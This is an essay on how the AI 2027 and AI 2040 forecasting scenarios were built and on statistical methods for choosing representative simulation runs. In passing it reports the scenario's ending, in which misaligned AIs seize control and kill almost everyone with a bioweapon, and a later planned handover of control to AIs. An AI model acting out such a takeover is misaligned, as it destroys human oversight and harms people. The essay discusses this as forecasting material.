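For the politics, which no takeoff model covers, the authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of advanced AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group chose that moment because it is the last one that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence, but in some the governments never grasp what is happening, in some China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to world war.

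These games are a small ensemble for the part of the future that the equations omit. They aren't random draws, so the share that ends in war doesn't give the probability of war. But they do show how much of AI 2027 is only one of many possible outcomes, since most of its dramatic events happen after April 2027.

### What the forecasts contributed

Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct, from memory, what each forecast had done for the story. Their account, combined with what Lifland told AXRP, comes to this:

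| Forecast | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | The authors had a first version in early 2024 and copied its numbers, and later revisions, into the text |
| AI goals | Supplied the goals that the AIs end up with |
| Security | Mostly confirmed that China could steal the model, and informed details such as cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | Settled which milestones to feature, how to space them, and how much AI speeds up research at each |
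| Timelines | A crude early version helped to support 2027, and the finished version mainly explained the authors' reasoning |

Compute figures are easy to copy because a writer can change them without changing the plot. In one chapter, the fictional company OpenBrain is building datacenters that could train a model with 10^28 operations. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training time at 150 days in a footnote, or about 8 × 10^20 operations per second. If the forecaster later decides that the company will have a fifth fewer chips, the writer can change the training time to 188 days without rewriting the scene.

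As Lifland said, changing dates and speeds would have taken far more rewriting, because the plot depends on them. China steals the model in early 2027, takeoff lasts about a year, and a committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. Because of the theft, China is only a few months behind at that point, which is the main argument for continuing to race. If takeoff lasted two years, the Chinese company would have another year to close the gap or fall further behind, and the American government would have another year to step in. The authors would have had to reconsider the vote and everything that follows from it.

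The takeoff forecast changed the time between coding automation, full research automation and superintelligence. The practice draft, which the authors scrapped, had used a simplified version of Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a crude version of their own takeoff model may then have changed the takeoff speed significantly, but they can't remember. With a simulated run, by contrast, anyone who has the code and the random seed can trace every number.

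Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". That's fair for compute and AI goals. For the dates, the research was mostly a check on a story that already existed, which is weaker support than deriving the dates from the research. The AI Futures Project itself presents the timelines forecast only as a justification for thinking that 2027 is plausible. The check was also easy to pass, because Lifland's 80% interval for the Superhuman Coder's arrival was so wide that a story set in 2035 would have passed too.

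### Joining forecasts made separately

A writer who takes the date from one forecast and the speed from another has to decide how the two are related. Suppose that in the two-variable example, one report gives the distribution of T, the years until coding automation, and another gives the distribution of S, the takeoff duration. The writer wants an early start and a quick takeoff, so picks from the fastest quarter of each. That means coding automation within 2.3 years and a takeoff of no more than about a year. Each has a 25% chance, but the chance of getting both depends on a correlation that neither report contains:

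| Correlation between ln T and ln S | Chance of both |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% |
| 0 | 6% |
| −0.6 | 1% |

The same story is about twelve times as likely in the top row as in the bottom row. Lifland expects early starts and fast takeoffs to go together, so AI 2027's pairing of an early date with a one-year takeoff fits his views. But the two published forecasts didn't include that link, so readers had no number to dispute.

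Separate forecasts can also rest on conflicting assumptions. The AI 2027 story uses both a compute forecast that covers chip production through 2027 and a takeoff forecast that assumes the company gets no more chips after the Superhuman Coder arrives. Extra chips would speed up research, so the story's takeoff is, if anything, slower than a consistent calculation would make it. The error is probably small over a single year, but it could be large in a longer takeoff, and the writer might never notice it because nothing forces the numbers in a handwritten story to be consistent. A single simulation would track the chips throughout.

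### From the model's output to the forecaster's own view

A single model that covers the whole period solves the joining problem, but the forecasters who built it may not believe its output. Lifland's adjustments to the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, were substantial:

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
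| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 1 year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within 3 years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

His previous model put the median for the Superhuman Coder at December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. This time he made a smaller allowance because the team had tested the new model better. He also worried that training data might run short, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. He adjusted his takeoff forecast to be faster, because chip production could be automated and companies with unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

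The right-hand column is not based on a simulated run. The ensemble contains runs in which the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2032, but in those runs it is late because of something in the model, such as slow growth in time horizons. Lifland moved his median to mid-2032 because of factors outside the model, so a story based on one of those runs would give the wrong explanation for his date.

The adjustments also combine a later start with a faster takeoff, whereas in the model a later start tends to come with a slower one. In the two-variable example, suppose a forecaster moves the median of T from 4 years to 5.5 and the median of S from 2 years to 1.5. Among simulated runs with T = 5.5, the median takeoff lasts 2.5 years, and only about a quarter of takeoffs last 1.5 years or less. A story built on the adjusted medians would be possible under the model but no longer typical.

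Some adjustments, such as a data shortage or an AI-run chip factory, give the writer material for the plot. But Lifland's delay came largely from mistakes that nobody had found, which give the writer no event to describe. The writer has to invent a reason for most of an eighteen-month delay or leave it unexplained.

At the time, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. This adjustment wouldn't have changed a story based on the median, but it meant readers should rely on the median less.

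By November 2026 the forecasters were drawing on several methods, which gave different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues listed these among others:

| Method | Arrival of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
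| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

A writer can choose among runs of the model in the first row, but extending a trend line gives only a date. For a story to reflect the group's overall view, with the SAR arriving in 2027, the writer would have to write the path to that date by hand.

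### A graph that didn't match the model

When AI 2027 came out, its authors shared a graph in which AI's time horizon climbs until the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. The curve looked like a result from their timelines model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) compared it with the model's actual output and found that it was barely within the range even of the runs that reach the Superhuman Coder in March 2027.

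Lifland agreed. He had meant the graph to show roughly what happens in the story, not the team's median forecast, and nobody had checked it against the model's runs before the release. He had planned to replace it with a central run but ran out of time. He called that his mistake and said he could instead have labeled the graph as not coming from the model. He and Kokotajlo promised to be more careful in future and awarded titotal $500 for this and other corrections. They rejected the larger conclusion that the model's results weren't worth taking seriously.

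The mistake matters even though the end date matched the story's, because very different curves can end at the same point. Suppose that AI can do one-hour tasks today and will do 1,024-hour tasks in two years, which is ten doublings. If the doublings are equally long, AI reaches 32-hour tasks after one year. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, it reaches only about 9-hour tasks. An AI that can do 9-hour tasks after one year would therefore be far behind the first curve but on track with the second.

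Filtering the model's runs for March 2027 and drawing the story's curve on top of them would have caught this. titotal put the model at about 300 lines of code, so the check would have taken little work. A hand-written run doesn't have to be central, but readers should be able to see where it falls among the simulated ones.

A published story also doesn't change when the model behind it is updated. By June 2025, two months after publication, Lifland had corrected the timelines model, and titotal pointed out that its dates were now years later than the story's. The new medians for the Superhuman Coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method. Lifland answered that the models still gave about a 25–40% chance of reaching that milestone by the end of 2027. The story's date had been close to the middle of the forecast and was now on its faster side.

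### AI 2040 and its timetable

While working on AI 2027, the authors tried for some time to write an ending in which humanity slows down for much longer than a few months, but Lifland told AXRP that they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. They could write such a slowdown in AI 2040, published in July 2026, because they were now recommending government actions instead of predicting them.

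In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to the delay that moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend this agreement, and they put it in the story because they want it to happen. They present its effects as predictions of what would follow if governments did agree. Before publication, the AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the new scenario would describe what its writers hoped governments would do but predict how the technology would develop, and Lifland agreed.

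The authors openly chose the dates for convenience. They think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and they want an agreement soon because they don't know how much time is left, but "for purposes of writing a concrete scenario, we need a concrete timeline". Superintelligence in 2030 fit Kokotajlo's views reasonably well, since in the spring of 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. It was early for Lifland, whose forecast had moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, according to the AI Futures Project. That would put Lifland's median for the Automated Coder around the start of 2031, after the story's default date for superintelligence. The 2029 agreement has to come before 2030 for the plot to work, and the authors wanted it to come only just in time.

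Four months later, in November 2026, the timetable looked too slow. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They forecast the SAR for 2027, so an agreement in 2029 would come after AI had taken over AI research. They still recommend an international agreement, but now want an industry-wide pause first.

The ten years of delay are harder to justify than the starting date, because no ensemble contains them. The AI Futures Model assumes that nobody holds AI back, so it can't predict how fast AI would improve under a treaty. A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts advised removing every date after the agreement, arguing that progress would then depend on things like alignment research and elections, which nobody can forecast that far ahead. A story can do without dates if each step waits for a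 condition, such as regulators being satisfied with a safety test. But the writer would then lose most of the economic detail, since the number of chips and robots depends on how many years have passed.

The same consultant had a more basic objection: AI 2040 is really an optimistic forecast. Readers can't tell which events its authors want, which they merely accept, and which they dislike but included for realism. The clearest example is the handover that gives the story its title. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. That could be the authors' ideal or just the best outcome they thought feasible. The consultant wanted a much slower handover and argued that how optimistic to be is a political choice, because a plan that treats a better outcome as unrealistic helps make it unrealistic.

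Kokotajlo publicly answered another of the consultant's criticisms, that the scenario accepts a sharp takeoff too readily, by pointing to his forecasting record and to how fast AI companies were already automating their own research. In response to the charge of optimism, a reader noted that the supplements discuss the handover and whether the policies are plausible. The scenario also asks critics to compare it with the best existing plans and not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". That is a good answer to someone who says the plan isn't perfect, but it doesn't tell a reader whether the authors chose 2040 or predicted it. Marking each major event as chosen or predicted would mostly solve that problem.

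The consultant also feared that the title would lead people to sum up the proposal as a recommendation to hand power to AIs by 2040. At least one early report, Axios' *First look* (2026), described it more favorably, as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

### Each added detail makes a story less likely

The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. If a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance given everything before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With thirty turning points, the chance is about one in 800.

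People often think a story is more likely when it has more detail, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every future with both events is also a future with the suspension. The invasion provides a reason for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to believe.

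A good scenario gives reasons throughout. Lifland told AXRP that readers find a scenario more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and he considers that an advantage. Some of the extra conviction is justified, because a worked example can show that an outcome the reader had assumed was impossible is possible, but some of it probably comes from the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known event in AI 2027, for example, comes in its racing ending, when misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. The AIs already run nearly everything by then, but Lifland recalled that many of the authors gave only about a 50% chance that AIs in that position would kill all humans. His own estimate is now lower.

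A story's low probability isn't a serious criticism by itself, since any real history would have looked just as unlikely if described in that much detail beforehand. It matters more whether the rest of the story depends on the unlikely detail. AI 2027 has its AIs use a bioweapon, but holds that humans would have lost control by then whatever method the AIs used. If there were ten possible methods, each with an 8% chance, and the AIs could use only one, a writer would have to pick a method with an 8% chance to illustrate an outcome with an 80% chance.

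The plot depends on OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which the story puts at three to nine months. Lifland said that a closer race would probably narrow the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI it sells, and could increase the pressure to race. By December 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have a lead as large as OpenBrain's. The lead didn't come from the timelines or takeoff model, so rerunning them wouldn't help a writer decide whether to change it.

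### Why the authors want the detail anyway

The main defence of writing the run by hand is that working out the details exposes problems that a general argument hides. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) says that most proposals for managing advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many futures. This makes them hard to judge, and a plan that nobody has worked through even once is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues propose testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, which they call "scenario scrutiny". They think most AI policies would fail the test.

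Their best evidence is that in 2025 they couldn't write a long slowdown. If they had argued only in general terms that humanity should slow down when AI looks dangerous, they might never have noticed how much the idea depended on American and Chinese politics. This evidence is limited, because they may simply have lacked the imagination to come up with a realistic treaty. But the failure showed them where the difficulty was, and they spent much of the following year working on it.

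Detail also gives critics something definite to attack. When AI 2027 came out, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. titotal was able to show that the graph was wrong because it had a specific curve to compare with the model's runs. Nobody could have criticized a vague statement that AI might automate coding in the next few years in that way, but it would also have been less useful.

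The alternative scenarios were less successful. Lifland told AXRP that people had submitted some, but they weren't as exciting as the team had hoped. He also said he was disappointed by how little good work had built on AI 2027. This weakens the argument that one detailed story will prompt others.

Larsen still wants a large set of competing scenarios, some predicting and some recommending. Several hand-written runs with different dates, speeds and governments would show readers some of the spread that a single story leaves out, but they would take a long time to write. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted when they released AI 2040 that it alone had taken up most of the group's time for a year. A computer can produce thousands of simulated runs from the same model.

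## Statistical methods for picking representative runs

A writer with thousands of simulated runs can use a statistical rule to choose one. The rule should select an actual run, so that the arrival date, the takeoff duration and everything else in the story come from a single solution of the equations. The pointwise median may not meet this requirement, because it can follow different runs at different times.

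The most central run is a reasonable default, and there are several ways to define "central". Some ensembles have no meaningful centre, and those need more than one story.

### The medoid

The medoid is the run with the smallest total distance to all the other runs. Finding it takes four steps:

1. Choose the variables that matter to the story.
2. Put them on comparable scales.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of runs.
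4. Add up each run's distances and take the run with the smallest total.

An ensemble of 10,000 runs has about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. Five runs are enough to show the method. These are invented, with T as the years until coding automation and S as the takeoff duration:

| Run | T (years) | S (years) | Total distance to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.17 |
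| B | 2.5 | 1 | 5.61 |
| C | 4 | 2.5 | 4.98 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 5.09 |
| E | 12 | 8 | 9.22 |

The distances use natural logarithms. For C and D, the logs of T differ by 0.41 and the logs of S by 0.22, so the Euclidean distance between the two runs is 0.46. C is the medoid because its total distance to the other runs is the smallest, slightly less than D's.

The median of T is 4 and the median of S is 2, but no run has both values, so a writer who combined them would describe a future that the simulation never produced. A writer who picks C gets a future that it did produce, with coding automation in year 4 and a takeoff half a year longer than the median.

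In the full two-variable example, which has thousands of runs, the medoid would be very close to T = 4 and S = 2, because the runs are spread symmetrically around that point on a log scale. Like the median-parameter run, it would put superintelligence at about year 6, a little before the median date of 6.4. Unlike the median-date run, it would have about the same takeoff duration each time the forecaster reran the simulation.

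In a model with feedback loops, median inputs may not produce typical outcomes, so the median-parameter run can be far from the medoid. The medoid is central in whichever variables the writer uses to compare runs, so a writer who wants a run with typical outcomes should compare runs by their outcomes.

Choosing the run whose inputs are closest to their medians overall gives a different kind of run. Suppose a model has 33 independent inputs, each following a bell curve, and the simulation has 10,000 runs. In the most central run, a typical input is still about 0.6 standard deviations from its median, compared with about 1 in an ordinary run. With so many inputs, no run comes close to the median on all of them. That's good for a story, because even the most central run has some of the surprises that the median-parameter run lacks.

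### How the settings change the winner

The rule is automatic only after the writer has made several choices. With the same five runs, different settings produce different medoids:

| Setting | Medoid |
|---|---|
| Logs of T and S, counted equally | C |
| T and S both in years, without logs | C |
| T alone | C |
| S alone | D |
| T in years and S in months, without logs | D |
| Logs, with three copies of S | D |
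| Logs, with D and E each counting as two runs | D |

Measuring the takeoff duration S in months instead of years makes every difference in S twelve times as large, so T hardly affects the distance between runs. Taking logs prevents this, because a takeoff twice as long is then the same distance away in any unit. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation also prevents it.

A takeoff model's outputs can overlap much like the three copies of S. The model might report the times from coding automation to full research automation, to expert-level AI and to superintelligence. These durations rise and fall together, so a writer who includes all three gives takeoff speed extra weight without deciding to. In the five-run example, D becomes the selected run once differences in takeoff count about a third more than differences in arrival time.

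The last row matters when a forecaster has reweighted the runs, as Halstead did with the AI Futures Model. The distances have to use the same weights, or the medoid will represent a forecast the forecaster has already rejected.

The rule still limits the writer's choice, because no weighting of the two log variables makes A, B or E the medoid. Someone who wants a six-month takeoff can't get it this way. The remaining freedom is mostly harmless if the writer fixes the settings before seeing which run is selected. A writer who has already seen the result can also publish the runs selected under other reasonable settings.

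Another rule is to pick the run with the most neighbours within a fixed distance. That run lies in the densest part of the ensemble, so if the writer measures distance in years, it will be a very early one, like the joint mode. The medoid is much less sensitive to a cluster of very early runs because it is chosen by its distance to every run, including the late ones.

### Ranking whole trajectories

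Two runs can have the same T and S and still differ a lot in between. One might speed up steadily while the other stalls for a year and then leaps ahead. To tell them apart, the writer has to compare the whole curves.

López-Pintado and Romo (2006), in *On the Concept of Depth for Functional Data*, proposed a simple way to do this, called band depth. Take two curves from the ensemble and shade the area between them. A third curve lies in the band if it never leaves the shaded area. Repeat this for every pair of curves, and count:

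band depth = (pairs whose band contains the curve) / (all pairs)

A curve that lies between many pairs of others has a high depth, and the deepest curve is the median of the ensemble. For single numbers, the method gives the ordinary median. López-Pintado and Romo also allow bands made from three or more curves, and found in simulations that this barely affected the ranking. One of their examples used the hip and knee angles of 39 children as they walked. The deepest curve was one child's actual movement, so it was physically possible.

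The five runs can also be treated as curves that step from stage 0 to stage 1 at coding automation and to stage 2 at superintelligence. Each of the ten pairs of curves forms a band, and a curve counts as lying in any band it helps to form. C is again the pick because it lies in eight of the ten bands, while B and D each lie in seven and A and E each lie in four.

One clear advantage of band depth over the medoid is that switching from years to months or taking logs of AI capability doesn't change the ranking, because band depth uses only which curve is higher at each date.

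This method can be too strict. A run F with coding automation in year 2 and superintelligence in year 12 would start earlier than B and finish later than D, so it would not count as lying in the band between them, even though it is inside most of the time. Curves from real simulations wiggle more and cross far more often. *Curve Band Depth* (2026) notes that one small excursion disqualifies a curve, which can leave many curves with depths near zero. The result also depends on how often the analyst samples each curve.

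The usual remedy is to give partial credit for the share of time that a curve spends in the band. Over the first 20 years, F is between B and D for 15.5 years, so that pair counts as 78%. Over 40 years it would count as 89%, because all the curves are at stage 2 in the later decades. A writer who uses this version should end the comparison soon after most runs have reached superintelligence. Otherwise, the later years, when the runs no longer differ, will make them all look alike.

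Partial credit also makes the method less sensitive to shape, even though shape was the reason for comparing whole curves. A run with six very strange months can still score well if the rest of it is ordinary, but those months may contain the main events of a takeoff story.

When several curves tie for deepest, López-Pintado and Romo average them. For a story, it's better to pick one of them, since the average may not be a run the model could produce.

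### Curve boxplots

*Curve Boxplot* (Mirzargar, Whitaker and Kirby, 2014) turns band depth into a chart. The chart shows the deepest curve as a line, the area covered by the deepest half of the ensemble as a dark band, and the area covered by the other non-outlying curves as a lighter band. Outliers appear as separate lines. The paper also extends the method to paths through two or three dimensions, so it can follow several variables at once.

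One of their tests used 50 simulated hurricane tracks, which they showed to about ten experts at the US National Hurricane Center. The experts agreed that the representative track should be one of the simulated ones, because it is then consistent with the simulation's physics. A track made from average winds might be one that no storm could follow. The consultation was small and informal, but the reasoning applies equally well to a takeoff model, where averages of chips, software and capability may not satisfy the model's equations.

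To compare two hurricane tracks, an analyst has to decide which point on one corresponds to which point on the other. Matching points by time makes an unusually fast storm look like an outlier, while matching them by distance travelled ignores speed and picks out storms with unusual routes. The experts preferred matching by distance for some purposes, because where a hurricane goes can matter more than how fast it moves.

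A writer comparing takeoff runs faces the same choice. If the writer matches runs by calendar date, one that begins five years late will look unusual from start to finish. If the writer counts years from coding automation instead, that run may look typical. The first method suits a story about when governments need to be ready, and the second suits one about how takeoff unfolds. The writer could also match runs by effective compute, which would compare the order of events but not how long they took.

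A curve boxplot would be useful alongside a finished story because it would show readers the chosen run as one line and how far the other runs spread around it.

### Percentiles at fixed dates hide the extremes

Forecasters more often draw bands from percentiles at each date. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) examines the problems with such charts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers simulated many possible epidemics. For each day, they sorted the runs by, say, the number of hospital admissions, marked the 25th and 75th percentiles, and then joined the marks across days.

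Percentiles calculated week by week can understate the peak of an epidemic because simulated epidemics peak at different times. Suppose ten simulated epidemics are identical except for their starting dates. Each has 1,000 admissions in its worst week and fewer than 100 in every other week, and no two peak in the same week. In any given week, at least nine of the ten are below 100, so the 75th percentile never reaches 100, and a hospital that planned for the 75th percentile would be overwhelmed in all ten epidemics.

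Juul and colleagues conclude that this standard approach systematically suppresses important information about an epidemic. A curve boxplot avoids this problem because its bands cover whole curves, including their peaks.

Takeoff is also a peak, at least in the speed of progress. Suppose that in the two-variable example, AI progress runs at ten times its normal speed during takeoff and at normal speed before and after. Every run has a takeoff, but at any given date no more than about 24% of the runs are in one. The 75th percentile of speed, calculated date by date, is therefore always normal speed, and a chart that shaded the middle half of the ensemble would show no acceleration.

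The example is extreme, because in a real takeoff model progress doesn't drop back to normal after superintelligence. But the same problem affects any quantity that surges and then subsides, such as spending on new datacenters, the rate of job losses or one company's lead over another. To find out how bad the worst month gets, a writer can record the worst month in each run and compare them. A central run chosen by band depth or as the medoid will at least have a worst month, although it may be milder than average.

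Single-number summaries can also hide how a run changes over time. In *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020) criticise the common practice of reducing each run to one value before searching for patterns, because the hidden changes may matter to a decision. They group the runs by their whole curves instead. A later extension, *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering*, does this for several outcomes at once.

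### When the ensemble has more than one centre

If the runs fall into distinct groups, the most central run may belong to none of them. Imagine nine runs with these takeoff durations, in years:

0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 3, 8, 9, 10, 12

The medoid is the run with a three-year takeoff. Every other takeoff lasts either a few months or most of a decade. A story about the medoid would show readers a moderate future, even though moderate futures are rare in the model.

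Clustering deals with this by grouping similar runs. The writer then finds the medoid of each group and reports the group's share of the runs. On a log scale, two clusters would be the four fast runs (44%), represented by a takeoff of half a year, and the five slower runs (56%), represented by a takeoff of nine years.

Weather forecasters pick representative runs every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble of forecasts and groups those with similar weather patterns over Europe and the northwest Atlantic. According to ECMWF's *Clustering*, the forecast closest to the centre of each cluster represents it. The system then labels each representative forecast with one of four standard weather regimes, so that forecasters can see whether the representatives differ in their large-scale pattern. ECMWF introduced this two-part system in November 2010.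 It describes clustering as a compromise, because condensing the ensemble may discard something important.

Clusters can contain quite unequal shares of the runs. Specq (2022) clustered the 51 members of a seasonal temperature forecast from Météo-France, the French weather service, into one scenario with 36 members and another with 15. A forecaster who showed only the larger group's map would leave out 29% of the ensemble. Specq used clustering because the real weather may differ from the ensemble mean, and the second scenario gives forecasters some idea of how.

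Choosing the number of clusters takes judgment. A clustering program set to find two groups will return two, whether or not the runs divide that way. The runs in the two-variable example form one continuous cloud, so cutting it in half would produce a "fast scenario" and a "slow scenario" with many nearly identical runs on opposite sides of the dividing line. The writer can test how well separated the clusters are, and can also plot the runs and look for a gap.

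The choice of scale also affects the grouping. In the list of nine takeoffs, the three-year run joins the slow group on a log scale, because three years is closer in ratio to nine years than to six months. In plain years, it is closer to six months and joins the fast group, making the shares 56% fast and 44% slow. The writer could therefore describe the same runs as mostly slow or mostly fast. With such a small majority, it would be better to report that the ensemble is about evenly split and that one run doesn't clearly fit either group.

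Whether clustering is useful depends on the takeoff model. The older model behind AI 2027 had nearly binary outcomes, so two stories would have suited it. The AI Futures Model has more runs in the middle, so one central run is less misleading. A writer could still divide its runs by whether better research taste is enough to make progress accelerate. That division is easier to explain than one found by a clustering algorithm because it has a cause in the model.

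A writer who wants two clearly different stories can instead choose, from each cluster, the run that is closest to its own cluster relative to its distance from the other clusters. This favours runs away from the boundary between clusters, but makes the chosen runs somewhat less typical.

### How climate scientists choose their futures

Climate researchers have had the same problem for longer. They have large collections of simulated futures, but their readers can absorb only a few. Two of their solutions are worth comparing because they deliberately avoid assigning probabilities to the chosen futures.

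The first is the storyline, which *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines as a physically self-consistent account of past events or plausible future ones. The researchers ask what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible, but don't estimate how likely the storyline is.

Proponents of storylines give four reasons for using them. People respond more readily to an event they can picture than to a statistic. A planner can start from a weak point, such as a tunnel that might flood, and work backward to the weather that would flood it. A researcher can use a storyline to hold one uncertain factor constant while studying another. Researchers can also use storylines to explore outcomes that the models miss.

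The third reason is the most useful for choosing runs. Scientists are much more confident that a warmer atmosphere holds more moisture than about how winds and storm tracks will change. If models shift the storms in different directions, their average can show a weak change that appears in none of them. Researchers have therefore fixed the amount of global warming and written separate storylines for different changes in European winds. For winter storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, the difference between the most extreme storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

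A takeoff writer could do the same with two uncertain factors, such as when coding automation arrives and whether successive doublings of AI capability get shorter or longer. Splitting each factor in two gives four storylines, and the writer can find the medoid of the runs that fit each one. This is like clustering, except that the writer chooses the dividing lines for a reason instead of letting a program find them. Filtering by date is the same method with only one factor.

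The second solution comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. IPCC's *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of its 2022 report on cutting emissions, relies on a database of 3,131 scenarios from many research teams. Of these, 2,266 covered the whole world, and 1,686 passed a check against historical trends. The chapter picks out just seven for special attention. Two illustrate high emissions. The other five, called Illustrative Mitigation Pathways, show different ways of limiting warming:

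- relying heavily on renewable energy
- reducing demand for energy and other resources
- removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air
- strengthening climate policy gradually
- combining climate policy with a broader shift to sustainable development

The IPCC didn't find these by calculating which scenarios were most central. Its authors first wrote a short storyline for each strategy, then filtered the database for scenarios that fit, applied stricter quality checks and made a final selection. According to the IIASA (2022) page that hosts the database, the authors looked for particular characteristics and a variety of models. The seven pathways come from six families of models. (IIASA is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria.)

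The numbers in each pathway fit together because they come from one simulation. The choice of that simulation is a judgment about which strategies policymakers should compare. The IPCC did not assess how likely each pathway is.

It also warns against treating the number of scenarios that reach an outcome as a measure of how likely that outcome is. The database contains whatever scenarios researchers chose to produce and submit, and some projects submitted far more than others. Of the classified scenarios, 97 keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, and only 29 exceed 4°C. This is mainly because more teams were studying the first outcome, so the counts don't show that it is three times as likely as the second.

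### Whether to give a share

The runs in a Monte Carlo ensemble are random draws from distributions that the forecaster chose, so if 40% of them are in one cluster, that kind of future has a 40% probability under the model. A takeoff writer can therefore report that share as a probability, which the IPCC can't do.

Some climate researchers would advise against relying on probabilities to choose a run. *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* argues that when uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance, a probability can give "the illusion of objectivity". Shepherd and colleagues add that climate models share some of their errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Both objections are at least as strong for takeoff models, because all the runs of one model share its equations, nobody has observed a takeoff from start to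 finish, and many inputs are educated guesses.

The forecasters behind these models already publish probabilities, and readers who get a single detailed story without one will probably assume that it's the forecast. It seems better to give the share of runs that the story represents and say whose inputs produced them, as in "about 40% of the runs with this forecaster's inputs". That wording doesn't claim that the world has a 40% chance of going this way.

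The share should also reflect any later adjustments. Lifland, for example, raised the chance of a takeoff under three years from the model's 43% to 60%. To match his view, a writer who divided the ensemble at three years would need to count each fast run as about 1.4 runs and each slow run as about 0.7. This weighting would shift the medoid of the whole ensemble toward faster takeoffs.

However, reweighting can't add what the model leaves out, such as automated chip factories or treaties, so a statistical rule can select only the technical outline of a story.

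A more structured form of judgment may help with the politics. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used one for a set of AI scenarios it completed in April 2025. It began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten broad stories and revised the stories with the help of 20 outside experts.

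CFG decided not to give likelihoods. Counting its combinations wouldn't have produced likelihoods, because the team had removed some combinations for convenience. For example, it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it didn't think such futures were unlikely.

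A writer could combine the two methods by taking the technical outline from a medoid and choosing the political events from a list like CFG's. The share of runs in the medoid's cluster would then apply only to the outline. If the cluster contains 40% of the runs and the writer thinks a treaty has a 25% chance in that kind of future, the combination has a probability of 10%, and further details would lower it.

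## How readers interpret and score the chosen run

Most people read one story, or a news report about it, remember a date, and never look at the ensemble. AI 2027 is the best-documented case, because journalists, forum users and its authors have all compared its date with later forecasts and with events.

### How 2027 became a prediction

In the scenario's introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their "best guess" and write that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also call the task impossible, and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It was reasonable for readers to treat the story as a prediction, but they ran into problems when they tried to compare it with a newer one.

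After the AI Futures Model came out at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the predicted date of doom had moved later. In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project criticised articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. All except Inc compared the old modal year with the new model's median-parameter date. The same four also mistook the website's default display for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs, as noted on the page.

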